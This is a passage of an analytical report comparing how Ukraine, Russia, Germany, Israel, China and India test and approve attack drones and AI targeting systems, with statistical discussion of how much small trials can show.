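The old stages add up to nearly seven years at the fast end, including one year for testing and approval, and more than 28 years at the slow end, including two. Abolishing testing and approval would therefore have saved Ukraine only 7% to 15% of the total.

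Most of the time saved comes from the way prototypes are developed. The state used to pay design bureaus, many of them Soviet in origin, to develop weapons, and a fifth of the research projects under way in 2020 had already run for 20 years or more. Officials told Bondar that many of these projects were used for corruption. Private firms now pay for their own early versions, and the first thing the military sees is a working prototype, according to CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*. The comparison is a little unfair to the old system, which had to produce missiles and armoured vehicles as well as small drones.

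Ukraine's old testing procedure was long, with factory tests, state trials and a review by a military commission, but its length didn't make it strong. Between 2014 and 2020 the state met only 13% of the General Staff's requests for new or upgraded equipment. A cross-national study that measured the strength of testing by the length of the procedure would have ranked Ukraine as strong in 2021.

Official figures for how long drone approval takes vary with the date and with when officials start counting. In late 2022 the defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, said that approving one or two drones had once taken up to two years, and that seven had just passed under simpler rules, according to Egypt Independent's *Ukraine's army says its drone approval process has been streamlined*. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, told Ukrainska Pravda (2023) that the wait had fallen from months to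 a few days. In 2024 the government cut the official limit from 20 days to 10. But according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Codification of new models of unmanned aerial systems (UAS)*, the 10 days start only when the maker's papers are complete. Bondar found that approval could still take up to three months, though drones and jamming equipment often needed only two weeks.

### What the state still checks

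Ukraine kept the last step of the old procedure, an approval that allows limited use in combat for as long as the war lasts. The maker submits five documents on the product's purpose, specifications, design and test results. A ministry commission reviews them, then approves the product and registers it for supply, a procedure known as codification. For drones and jammers, the General Staff's directorate for unmanned systems runs whatever tests it considers necessary and issues the approval itself. Makers of other weapons can run their own tests, and the ministry lends test ranges and experts to those who can't. In general, the tests check the product against its maker's claims.

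On 2 March 2026 the government loosened these rules again. Makers no longer need the state to confirm that a product is urgently needed, according to Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products* (2026). They also write and approve their own technical specifications and only have to register them. When the state buys small drones and jammers, it accepts a certificate from the maker in place of its standard quality checks. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*, the manufacturer is fully responsible for quality. The certificate rule may be older than the rest, since the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reported a very similar one in June 2025.

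The specification describes what the drone should do, and the certificate confirms that a delivered batch matches it. A maker whose recognition software works only in daylight can therefore register a daylight specification and pass every check, so the buyer has to notice that the specification doesn't cover night use.

The ministry codified 1,000 products in the first half of 2026, up from 659 in the same period of 2025, and Ukrainian makers produced 892 of the 1,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine built 90% of its newly authorized weapons itself* (2026). The ministry said that all of them had passed the necessary tests and confirmed their declared characteristics. Since March, however, the makers have decided what to declare, which makes the test results less reassuring.

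Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine approves more than two new drone systems a day this year* (2026) counts 413 drone systems approved over six months. Showing 90% reliability takes 22 failure-free flights per system, or 9,086 in total, which is about 50 a day. Ukraine plans to build seven million drones in 2026, so at one drone per flight, the tests would use up about 0.3% of half a year's output. Range time and skilled staff are probably much scarcer than drones. The ministry's announcements don't give the number of flights each model made.

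### How combat reports replace trials

Codification lets a product onto the market, and units then choose much of what they use. Commanders can buy drones and short-range jammers without asking the General Staff, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Government decision enhances the efficiency of drone procurement*. In December 2024 the government set aside $650 million for units to spend on drones over the next 11 months.

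Many of these purchases go through an online market run by Brave1, a government body that connects arms makers with investors and military units. More than 1,500 units can buy there, and orders reach the front in seven days or less on average, according to Columbia University's school of public policy (Columbia SIPA, 2026). Soldiers order on their own phones, and their reviews go to the makers. The school considers this openness incompatible with current US rules.

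Suppose a brigade orders 50 drones of a new model, and within days the pilots find that the video cuts out near one type of Russian jammer. They tell the maker's engineers, and the brigade's workshop fits a different transmitter in the meantime. If the next batch has the same fault, the brigade buys another model and writes a bad review. Unit workshops routinely replace video transmitters and try other controllers, adapting every week to Russian jamming, according to the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, found that units often changed their tactics and equipment faster than formal procurement could respond.

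Combat also provides far more flights than a test range. A fault that ruins one flight in a hundred will probably stay hidden in 22 test flights, but it should appear about ten times in 1,000 combat flights. It is still hard to recognise, because jamming, bad weather, a tired pilot and a loose connector can all leave the operator with the same blank screen.

Comparing two drone models also takes many flights. If one hits 30% of the time and the other 40%, it takes about 350 flights of each to tell them apart by the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm). Few units could fly that many before the enemy's jamming changed, but dozens of units could do it together if they recorded failures in the same way and someone combined the results.

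For much of the war, this information didn't reach the people who planned the largest purchases. The National Agency on Corruption Prevention (NACP, 2026) found that officials had too much discretion over requirements, neglected data on how drones performed in battle, and sometimes asked for a specific product by name. A March 2026 order now requires the ministry to base its drone requirements on battlefield data and to spend most of the money on models that have proved effective. Central purchasing is still the main part of the formal system, according to CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine's Military Is Going Digital*. So for about four years, units and makers exchanged feedback quickly, but much of Ukraine's central buying made poor use of it.

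### Where the substitute works

Feedback from the field works best when weapons are cheap. Most of the expendable attack drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000, so a unit can lose several to a software fault and launch another. Fixing such a drone after fielding costs little more than fixing it before, so a long test would save little money. Discovering the same fault by losing a million-dollar missile would be far more expensive.

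Learning in combat also needs many users, because a single unit may blame its own pilots for a fault that 30 units would trace to the maker. Having many models to choose from helps units drop a bad one, since there is usually another to buy, but it also splits the flights among more products and makes each one harder to judge. Ukrainian forces already use more than 70 systems that rely on AI and computer vision to strike targets.

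The pilot may matter most to learning in combat. First-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's camera, send back pictures for most of the flight. The pilot can break off an attack on a wrong target and later describe what went wrong. A drone that has cut its link sends back nothing. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that such weapons may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it hard to establish whether an attack was lawful. The lack of records would also make it hard for engineers to learn from the attack. Combat therefore becomes a weaker substitute for testing as drones become more autonomous.

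Some faults go unnoticed even when a drone has a pilot. Soldiers have good reason to report a drone that misses, but less reason, and often no opportunity, to report one that hit a civilian's van the software had labelled as a military truck. A review system mainly records whether the weapon satisfied its buyer and doesn't include accounts from the people it hit by mistake.

### The trial of seven makers

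In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported a trial closer to a conventional test, in which it and Brave1 had tried out automatic guidance on drones from seven companies. The ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes it as the first large trial of this technology under one scenario with clear criteria.

Each company used a multirotor drone larger than 10 inches that could carry at least 2 kg. The drone had to fly 2 km, then detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away. The pilot then let go of the controls, and the drone had to hit the vehicle by itself. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed, and the organisers recommended their products for purchase.

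Passing says less about a module's quality than it might seem. Suppose that a guidance module hits with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts don't affect each other. The chance of three hits is p³, and the chance of exactly two is 3p²(1 − p). Adding these gives the chance of passing:

3p² − 2p³

It makes no difference whether a team that hits twice in a row flies the third time, because it has already passed.

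| True hit rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 90% | 97% |

A module that misses half the time is as likely to pass the test as to fail it, and one that hits 80% of the time still fails about one test in ten. A module with a 20% hit rate passes about a tenth of the time, so a pass alone supports, at 90% confidence, only the claim that the hit rate is at least about 20%. At the same confidence, 22 flights without a failure support a claim of at least 90%.

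The group's results are more informative. If all seven modules had a true hit rate of 50%, the chance of six or more passing would be only about 6%. For six passes to be the expected result, a hit rate shared by all seven would have to be about 76%. So most of the modules probably had hit rates well above 50%, but the trial can't show which ones, and a weak module could easily be among the six that passed.

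A longer trial could distinguish a module that hits 80% of the time from one that hits 50% of the time. If each company flew 20 times and needed 14 hits, the better module would pass 91% of the time and the worse one only 6%. Testing seven companies would take 140 flights instead of at most 21. At about $1,000 a drone, the extra flights would cost roughly $119,000 if every drone were lost, which is very little for a military that plans to buy such drones in large numbers.

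The conditions matter as much as the number of flights. The ministry's account describes one kind of vehicle at one distance, and doesn't mention jamming, darkness, decoys, nets or civilian traffic. The trial tested whether the software could follow and hit a vehicle, but apparently not whether it would choose the right one on a busy road. Two hits in three may be a sensible filter for choosing which products to try at the front, but it would be a poor basis for letting a drone search for targets by itself.

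### How much autonomy is in use

The ministry said in the same announcement that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. It did not give the starting number or the number of attempts, so the increase could come from better software, more drones that carry it, or both.

The software is cheap enough to explain rapid growth. Steckler reports that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for $300 per drone, and that AI assistance raises the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. If a drone costs $700 and reaches its target 15% of the time, each arrival costs about $4,670. With the module, the drone would cost $1,000 and arrive 75% of the time, or about $1,330 per arrival. Bondar gives similar figures, but both sets come from CSIS and shouldn't count as separate evidence. Reaching the target is also easier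 than destroying it, and Steckler adds that the strikes remain imprecise.

Most of these systems would be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. A pilot picks a vehicle, the software locks on, and the drone keeps going if jamming breaks the link. Steckler found in August 2026 that the vast majority of drones in the war were far from autonomous and that every unmanned system still needed at least one pilot. Groups of drones can coordinate to some extent, but the chief executive of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026. Kostiuk and colleagues found that AI mostly helped people process information and guide weapons, while humans still made the lethal decisions.

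Interceptors are further along. Martin Chomsky, in *Ukraine scales autonomous interceptor drones able to engage Shahed-type UAVs*, describes one that automates 95% of the work of shooting down an attack drone, from launch to impact. The operator selects the target on a screen and gives the order, and the interceptor flies to the drone, identifies it and hits it. It went from prototype to combat in the Kharkiv region in less than a year. Interception is easier to automate safely because little else in the night sky looks like an attack drone and few civilians are there.

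Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claims that in a 2024 test near Chasiv Yar, ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers with no human part in the final decision. His claim appeared in a report of 10 June 2026, which Small Wars Journal later examined. He is the only source for the deaths, the number of drones and the absence of an operator. Kyiv hasn't confirmed the claim and officially doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Even if the account is true, the attack may not have been the first of its kind, given the disputed United Nations account of the Kargu-2 in Libya.

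Small Wars Journal also says that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. That can't accurately describe current practice, since the pilot let go of the controls for the final approach in the ministry's own trial. The rule probably covers the decision to attack, which the ministry says a human still makes.

Even if the 2024 story is true, it describes only ten drones in one place. Two years later, Steckler wrote that every system still had a pilot. First use in combat, with hardly any formal testing, did not quickly lead to a working fleet. Unreliable software, official policy and commanders' caution could each explain this, and the published evidence doesn't distinguish between them.

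### Russia's route

Russia inherited the same Soviet procedure as Ukraine, in which a manufacturer tests a prototype, a commission runs state trials, and the Defence Ministry formally accepts the weapon into service. The Uran-9, a radio-controlled tracked robot with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles, shows that formal acceptance can mean little. Russia tried it out in Syria.

In 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Defence Ministry institute, described the results of testing the Uran-9 combat robot at a conference in St Petersburg. Operators could control the robot over only 300 to 500 metres among low buildings. They lost the link 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The weapons were unstable when the robot fired on the move. Anisimov concluded that such robots would not be ready for conventional combat for another ten to fifteen years. Russia accepted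 the Uran-9 into service the following year, and it has had little or no visible role in Ukraine. The military's own researchers found serious faults and described them in public, but this did not prevent formal approval, and approval did not produce a useful fleet.

The Lancet, an attack drone that circles until its operator finds a target, had more success. ZALA, a company in the Kalashnikov group, presented it in 2019, and Russian forces used it in Syria before it became one of their main weapons against Ukrainian artillery. ZALA kept changing the airframe and warhead during the war, and later versions appear to lock on to a target near the end of the flight. Public evidence of its accuracy comes largely from footage that Russian sources released, which probably leaves out many misses. The Lancet was a modest step in autonomy, since an operator normally picks the target.

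Newer Russian weapons may go further. On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use an autonomous guidance system, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Russia began developing this technology in 2023, and some designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. They run on cheap single-board computers, such as the Raspberry Pi 4 or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. Any drones over Kyiv that chose their own targets would meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, but Kryzhanivska's account leaves open how many did.

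The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, thinks that Russia is using cities as a test range. Over 48 hours it sent roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at Kyiv in daylight, although such drones are more effective at night. Luzghin argues that daylight helps Russia calibrate the cameras that guide them, and that civilians' videos of the damage give its engineers free feedback. This would be a crude form of learning in combat, in which residents suffer the consequences of errors. It's plausible, because engineers who get no pictures from a drone need another way to see where it landed. But Luzghin is inferring intent from the pattern of attacks, and Russia may also have wanted to frighten people or exhaust the air defences.

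Russia has also shortened its formal path to fielding during the war. Volunteer workshops supply drones outside state orders, and in 2024 the Defence Ministry created Rubicon, a centre that combines combat drone units with training and trials of new equipment. Rubicon gives engineers quick access to combat results, much as Brave1 does, but is more centralised and publishes far less about failures.

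Central control may help with production. Both armies now use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries commands that jammers cannot block. Ukrainian developers experimented with them from 2022 but struggled to produce them in quantity, according to Kostiuk and colleagues, while Russia copied the idea and expanded production from November 2024. Some Ukrainian leaders had initially resisted the drones because they looked low-tech, Kryzhanivska told Steckler. Russia built a large fleet sooner, and production capacity and senior officers' preferences seem to explain that better than testing does.

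### Is Ukraine's testing weak?

Ukraine probably gets feedback on its drones faster than any military that isn't at war. A maker can hear about a fault within a day and send a changed drone within weeks. The Pentagon's testing office has more independence and better instruments, but far less contact with combat.

Combat gives Ukraine huge amounts of data, and manufacturers can book state test ranges online. But the trial of guidance modules, with at most 21 flights for seven companies, suggests that controlled testing is still limited.

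Ukraine's testing is weakest on independence. The directorate that tests drones belongs to the General Staff, which represents the users, so the makers don't control it. But the ministry that approves products also presents the growing number of approvals as an achievement. Brave1 gives makers grants and helps them through codification, and also ran the trial that recommended six of them for purchase. The NACP is outside the ministry and has criticised it openly, but its job is to prevent corruption, not to test drones.

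Authority to reject a product is split between the state and commanders. The state can refuse to codify it, though since 2026 it has had fewer grounds to do so. A commander can refuse to buy it, which may matter more to the maker. The published procedure does not require anyone to tell a legislature that a weapon has failed, as DOT&E must in the United States.

Ukraine's testing institution is very strong in feedback but weak in independence, so calling it weak overall would be misleading. This combination has suited cheap drones with pilots. It would be much less suited to drones that choose their own targets, because the main risk with those is an error that the buyer doesn't see.

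The approach doesn't seem to depend on one politician. Fedorov became defence minister in January 2026, pushed the codification reform and lost the job in a July reshuffle. The reshuffle exposed a split between the military's old guard and younger innovators, according to PBS's *Ukraine fights under an interim defense chief after Zelenskyy's contested government shake-up* (2026). The ministry still published the results of the guidance trial in September, under a successor.

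### What the war explains

Ukraine cut its approval procedure in the same years that it gained hundreds of new arms companies, large drone budgets and an urgent reason to accept faulty weapons. Fedorov said the country had seven drone makers at the start of the invasion and more than 500 by 2026. With that many makers and an invasion to fight, Ukraine would probably have fielded drones quickly even if each one had spent three more months in trials.

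War alone isn't enough to speed up fielding, though. Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces in the Donbas since 2014, and private firms had started building drones, yet approval still took one to two years. The difference in 2022 was the scale of the danger. Steckler argues that a total war with an equal adversary would remove most barriers to military AI but leave some of the technical and industrial ones.

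The timing of AI guidance supports that view. Approval was already quick by 2023, but the ministry reported the tenfold rise in AI-guided strikes only in 2026. If paperwork had been the main obstacle, the rise should have come earlier. Its timing probably depended on the software, the price of small computers and the supply of trained pilots. Kostiuk and colleagues advise militaries to train people early, because they can't shorten the training later.

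The end of the war would provide a better test. Current approvals are valid only in wartime, and officials expect every system to go through the full procedure once the fighting stops. At the rate of early 2026, each further year of war would add about 2,000 products that need to go through it.

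## Case studies of China, Israel, Germany and India

Ukraine and Russia are testing their drones during a war, so it is hard to tell how much of their speed comes from light testing and how much from wartime urgency. Germany, Israel, China and India are in more varied circumstances. Germany is buying its first large batch of attack drones in peacetime. Israel was fighting a much weaker enemy when it relied on AI to find targets in Gaza. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, and India has a slow peacetime procedure that it bypasses with emergency purchases. For each country, this section covers who tests, whether the testers can stop a system from being fielded, how long approval takes and how the fielded system has performed. Some of this information is missing because of secrecy, especially for China.

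### Germany's attack drones

In April 2025 the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, signed two contracts for loitering munitions, which are attack drones that circle before they dive. One was for the HX-2 from Helsing and the other for the Virtus from Stark, both young companies. Combat troops would receive the drones early, test them and report back, and military leaders would then decide whether to order more, according to the defence publisher Janes. The HX-2 can find and follow a target with its own computer vision, but Helsing says a person stays involved in critical decisions, so it is probably semi-autonomous in normal use.

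Germany's procurement office buys these drones and also runs the weapons and ammunition test centre at Meppen, where its engineers carried out the live-warhead trials. Troops tried the drones at the Altmark combat training centre. Germany has no counterpart to the Pentagon's testing office, which reports bad results to legislators. But the budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, must approve large defence contracts, so politicians can stop a drone by refusing to fund it.

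The Virtus did badly at first. In autumn 2025 it failed twice in a Bundeswehr evaluation in Germany and days later missed both its targets in an exercise at a British Army base in Kenya, according to The Jerusalem Post, which drew on the *Financial Times* and *Handelsblatt*. One drone in Germany veered off course, its battery caught fire and the wreckage fell into woodland. Another burned on impact in Kenya after a battery malfunction.

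A drone that truly hit 90% of the time would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing four times in a row. That assumes the flights were independent, and the battery trouble in both places suggests they may not have been. If one fault caused several of the misses, Stark could have improved the drone a lot by fixing it.

In December the head of the Bundeswehr, General Carsten Breuer, said that both drones had destroyed targets with a probability above 90% in new trials, which he considered enough to start buying them. This may be consistent with the earlier leaks, although DroneXL (2025) wrote that it contradicted them. Stark may have fixed the fault between October and December, or the December trial may have been easier, since footage shows the drones homing in on a truck-sized target. The number of shots also matters, because nine hits in ten would show with 90% confidence only that the true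 hit rate was at least about 66%.

Helsing's HX-2 has a longer public record, and its results have varied widely by location. In Ukraine it reached its target in five of 14 evaluated missions, and system faults caused most of the losses, according to data reported by ECCI, a security research centre. Helsing replied that the drone had hit close to 100% of its targets in trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya. American soldiers later recorded 15 kills and two near-misses in 17 engagements during an exercise near NATO's eastern flank, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Soldiers Test Helsing HX-2 AI Strike Drone Achieving 15 Kills* (2026).

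| Trial or deployment | Drone | Result | True hit rates the result leaves open (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Kenya, autumn 2025 | Virtus | 0 of 4 | 0–60% |
| Ukraine, combat | HX-2 | 5 of 14 | 13–65% |
| US Army exercise, 2026 | HX-2 | 15 of 17 | 64–99% |

If the HX-2 had the same true hit rate in Ukraine and in the American exercise, chance would produce a gap this large in the exercise's favour only about once in 300 times, so the difference is probably real. The exercise included electronic interference, so jamming alone may not explain the gap. The exercise drones may also have run newer software, and exercise targets don't shoot back or need to hide to survive. A German official who looked only at the trials would have expected far better results than Ukrainian troops got.

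### How the results affected the German contracts

The government planned how to spend the money in November 2025, before the successful December trials. Days after the Virtus failures, it intended to give Helsing, Stark and the established arms maker Rheinmetall about €300 million each, for up to 12,000 drones in total. Most of the drones would go to a new German brigade in Lithuania, according to DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025).

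Rheinmetall then failed to produce a working demonstrator for the tests, according to a Bloomberg report cited by DroneXL (2026), and the government went ahead with the other two companies. Andreas Schwarz, a Social Democrat on the budget committee, said Rheinmetall would still get the same spending plan because "we want to treat everybody equally", according to Defense News' *Once reluctant Germany goes big on one-way attack drones* (2026). The committee approved the Helsing and Stark contracts on 25 February 2026. DefenseMirror's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army’s Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract* (2026) reports that on 15 April the committee approved a framework agreement for a third supplier, worth up to almost €2.4 billion with a firm order of almost €300 million, and that German media expected Rheinmetall to get it. Failing to bring a working drone to the tests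 therefore seems to have delayed Rheinmetall by about seven weeks.

Test results have had more influence on how many drones Germany will buy. In February the committee capped each contract at €1 billion and required a new vote for anything above that, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). The options to buy more drones also depend on the technology proving mature. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* calls this "control-by-instalment". The politicians can stop a purchase, which the Pentagon's testers mostly cannot, but they depend on the ministry for their facts. The newspaper junge Welt, citing *Der Spiegel*, reported that members had received neither prices nor quantities shortly before the April vote.

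The Virtus completed its live-warhead trials in August 2026 and the HX-2 in mid-November. According to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026), firm orders still cover only qualification, the process of proving that the weapon meets the contract, and mass-production orders have to wait. Höller (2026) reports in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* that the military planned first deliveries and troop training before the end of the year. A photograph in CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026) shows a Virtus flying low towards an old Leopard 1 tank. Such a trial can show that the warhead works, but it provides little evidence of how the drone will cope with decoys, nets or smoke.

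Germany signed trial contracts in April 2025, and parliament approved the first orders ten months later. In November 2026, 19 months after the trial contracts, Germany still had no mass-production order. This pace is fast for Germany but slow compared with Ukraine's. The public has learned about the failures mainly from anonymous witnesses and about the successes from generals and the companies, so nobody outside the ministry can work out an overall hit rate.

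### Israel's targeting software

The best-documented Israeli case is Lavender, software that marks people in Gaza as likely members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Officers decided whether to strike the people it marked, so it didn't make the bombs autonomous by the Pentagon's definitions. But an autonomous weapon would also have to choose whom to attack, as Lavender did, and Lavender's approval shows what a military may accept as a test when it is in a hurry.

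This account of Lavender comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the magazine +972 for an April 2024 report, which the AI Incident Database has archived. Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, developed the system. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that about 90% of them were members of the armed groups. The military then approved Lavender for wide use, as Ynetnews also reports.

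The software's developers and users belonged to the same intelligence service, so nobody had to negotiate a contract or pass an acceptance trial run by another organisation. This also meant that the people who judged the software needed its output. One officer told the magazine that commanders constantly pressed them for more targets.

Statistically, the check was better than many weapons trials. If the staff checked 300 people and judged 270 correct, the true figure at that time was probably between 86% and 93%. But the sample could only show how often Lavender's results matched the judgments of the intelligence staff, whose records might be wrong. It also measured only one moment. A program of this kind gives each person a score, and the military chooses how high the score must be. If commanders lower the cutoff to get more targets, the new names will on average be less certain, and the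 90% figure will no longer apply.

Israeli commanders approved the software knowing that it was 90% accurate, which means that it misidentified about 1,000 of every 10,000 people it marked. According to the officers, they often spent only about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. That check would catch a woman marked by mistake but not a man. Israel's test was quick and gave a fairly clear answer, but the system's safety still depended on what commanders considered acceptable.

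The Israeli military disputes much of this. In its reply, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. It also rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) weighs this denial against the press reports.

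The two accounts partly conflict, because a database that ranks people by likely membership does make a prediction. But both could be true about the checks. The written rules may have required an independent examination, while officers under pressure spent 20 seconds on it. Settling the matter would require the targeting logs, which Israel keeps secret. So the 90% figure rests on anonymous sources. They seem credible because they described their own conduct unfavourably, but outsiders can't audit the figure.

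Other reporting suggests that Israel did run internal checks on its AI tools. Former senior officers told the *Washington Post*, in an investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, that an internal audit had found some of the programs for processing Arabic inaccurate because they missed slang. It is less clear whether such findings reached the people who could change the software. Analysts at RUSI, a London defence think tank, saw no sign of a process for correcting the model during operations (*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*). As with the Ukrainian drone reviews, the feedback is weakest on mistaken targets, since an analyst who approves a strike on the wrong man may never find out.

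### What Chinese writers say about testing

American officials often worry that China will cut corners on testing to catch up, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Lawfare. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick checked this against what Chinese specialists tell each other. He read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Twenty of these came from people in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or its academies, and 16 from engineers and researchers in the arms industry.

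These writers generally agree that testing is essential, but they complain that China lacks standards for testing intelligent weapons, that trials are expensive and can be dangerous, and that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. Some want standard datasets for judging AI-guided missiles and special test sites for unmanned equipment. Others want each part of a weapon tested alone and then again as part of the whole, so a drone would have to pass by itself before joining a swarm. RAND Corporation studies that Bresnick cites found that Chinese experts expect the side with the better network of connected weapons and sensors to win. Such a network would need an especially large number of tests.

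They also worry about data. China has no recent war to supply combat examples, and its exercises are smaller and less intense than real battles. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy note that some military records are on paper and few people digitise them. Some argue that even real combat data would be hard to use, because confusion and enemy deception make it difficult to label what happened. Their proposed solutions include simulation, methods that learn from few examples, and partnerships with commercial firms. As in the American case, engineers would still need real data to check a simulator.

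Many of the writers distrust the technology itself. They fear that AI weapons could attack civilians or their own side, or start or escalate a war, and at least one urges caution in using them. Most still want China to develop such weapons, because they see AI as the PLA's best chance of overtaking the United States.

The study is good evidence of what these specialists worry about, but weaker evidence of how the PLA tests. Many of the writers have no access to secret programmes, and those who do couldn't write about them. Censors may also have removed some articles. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick treated recommendations as implied criticism, so a call for better testing standards counted as a sign that the writer thought the existing ones were poor. That is reasonable, but an American journal read the same way would look just as pessimistic. The articles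 are also at least four years old, and most appeared before or around the time China changed its rules.

### Who approves Chinese weapons

In February 2022 Xi Jinping signed new regulations on the testing and assessment of military equipment. Xinhua's *Xi signs order on military equipment assessment* (2022) gives the general purpose of the 56 articles but little detail about how they work. Zhou Chenming, a Beijing military analyst, told Chan of the *South China Morning Post* that their main purpose was to give the PLA the final decision, because it uses the weapons. If so, Chinese testers gained authority over manufacturers but remained in the same chain of command as the buyers.

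Corruption could make that authority worthless. In July 2023 the Equipment Development Department, which manages the PLA's weapons buying, began investigating bidding dating back to October 2017. By the end of the year 15 senior officers and defence executives had lost their posts, including nine senior officers from the department and the Rocket Force, according to MP-IDSA's *Xi Jinping’s Crackdown on Corruption in the PLA*. JURIST's *China military court hands down suspended death sentence to former defense ministers* reports that Li Shangfu, who had led the department before becoming defence minister, received a suspended death sentence in 2026, along with another former minister. ISDP's *Marching on Quicksand* says that about 3,000 private companies were involved in military production by 2018, and that Chinese researchers worried about unqualified firms supplying substandard parts.

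These cases concern contracts more than testing, but on 20 April 2026 the PLA's own newspaper, *PLA Daily*, described a deputy brigade commander testing unmanned mine-clearing vehicles on ground full of barbed wire, obstacles and trenches. A technician from the manufacturer, who had expected flat ground, quietly asked him to "ease up", but he refused. The article also mentions other officers whom the PLA had punished for accepting lavish meals from factory staff and overlooking poor equipment, as Takshashila Institution's *Clean, Intelligent and Information-Based* explains.

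An official newspaper chose this story to teach a lesson, so it isn't evidence of how often officers refuse. But editors seldom warn against something that never happens. In the story, a field unit did the testing with the manufacturer's staff present.

The PLA's procurement requests suggest that it wants to adopt AI quickly. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of its public requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found that it wanted AI in every domain of warfare. But most of these requests were for software that supports command, sensing and targeting, and they don't show what units have received. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick thinks that centralised decision-making and a possible shortage of technically skilled staff could hold back adoption.

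China seems to order autonomous weapons hastily despite the caution in its journals, and the public can't see what happens in between. The government publishes no approval times for these weapons, no failure rates and no list of systems that testers have rejected. The purges could affect approvals in different ways. Officials may be slower to approve a weapon when a colleague has just gone to prison for doing so, or they may find it harder to approve a bad one. There also won't be much evidence about how Chinese autonomous weapons perform until one is used in combat.

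### India's long trials

The developer of an Indian weapon, often a laboratory of the state-run Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), normally tests it first. The service that will use the weapon then holds field trials, sometimes in deserts or high mountains and in both summer and winter, so missing a winter can delay the weapon by a year. Meanwhile, other government staff check its quality and how easily troops can maintain it. The service can refuse a weapon that falls short, and the Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits the government for parliament, can criticise the result afterwards.

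An internal review by India's Defence Ministry, which Indian media reported in 2018, found that trials and evaluation took an average of 89 weeks, about three times as long as the rules allowed. The tender stage before them took 120 weeks, so paperwork caused more of the delay than trials did.

The length of a trial doesn't show how much anyone learned from it. A service that flies a drone 22 times in 89 weeks averages about one flight every four weeks. A range that flew it twice a day would complete the same number of flights in 11 days. The longer trial would be more informative if it covered both summer and winter, but not if the drone sat unused for most of that time, awaiting approval for the next round.

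In a report that reached parliament in December 2022, India's auditor found that 119 of 178 DRDO projects had missed their original deadlines, and that 49 had needed more than twice the planned time. Of the 86 projects that DRDO had declared successful, 20 had missed at least one of their main objectives, so DRDO's verdict on those 20 was misleading. But the figures cover all of DRDO's development work, not only its trials, and we know about the problem because India's auditor publishes its findings.

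The system worked better for India's Tapas surveillance drone. The government approved the project in 2011 and expected the drone to be ready in 2016. The military wanted it to fly at 30,000 feet and stay up for 24 hours. In trials it reached about 28,000 feet and 18 hours, and by early 2024 DRDO had dropped it as a priority project. The trials produced exact and useful information, but only about 13 years after the project began. In October 2024 India signed a contract for 31 American MQ-9B drones, which belong to a family with a long record elsewhere. A strict test and slow development together led to an import, much as the bypass prediction would suggest.

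Emergency powers let India's services buy weapons urgently, outside the full procedure. The army used these powers to order 480 Nagastra-1 loitering munitions from an Indian company and had received the first 120 by mid-2024. India used loitering munitions, some of Israeli design, in its brief conflict with Pakistan in May 2025. The government reported successful strikes but gave no hit rates. India thus fields weapons slowly through the normal process and fairly quickly through emergency purchases, but the public knows little about how well the quickly bought weapons work.

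### India's framework for trustworthy AI

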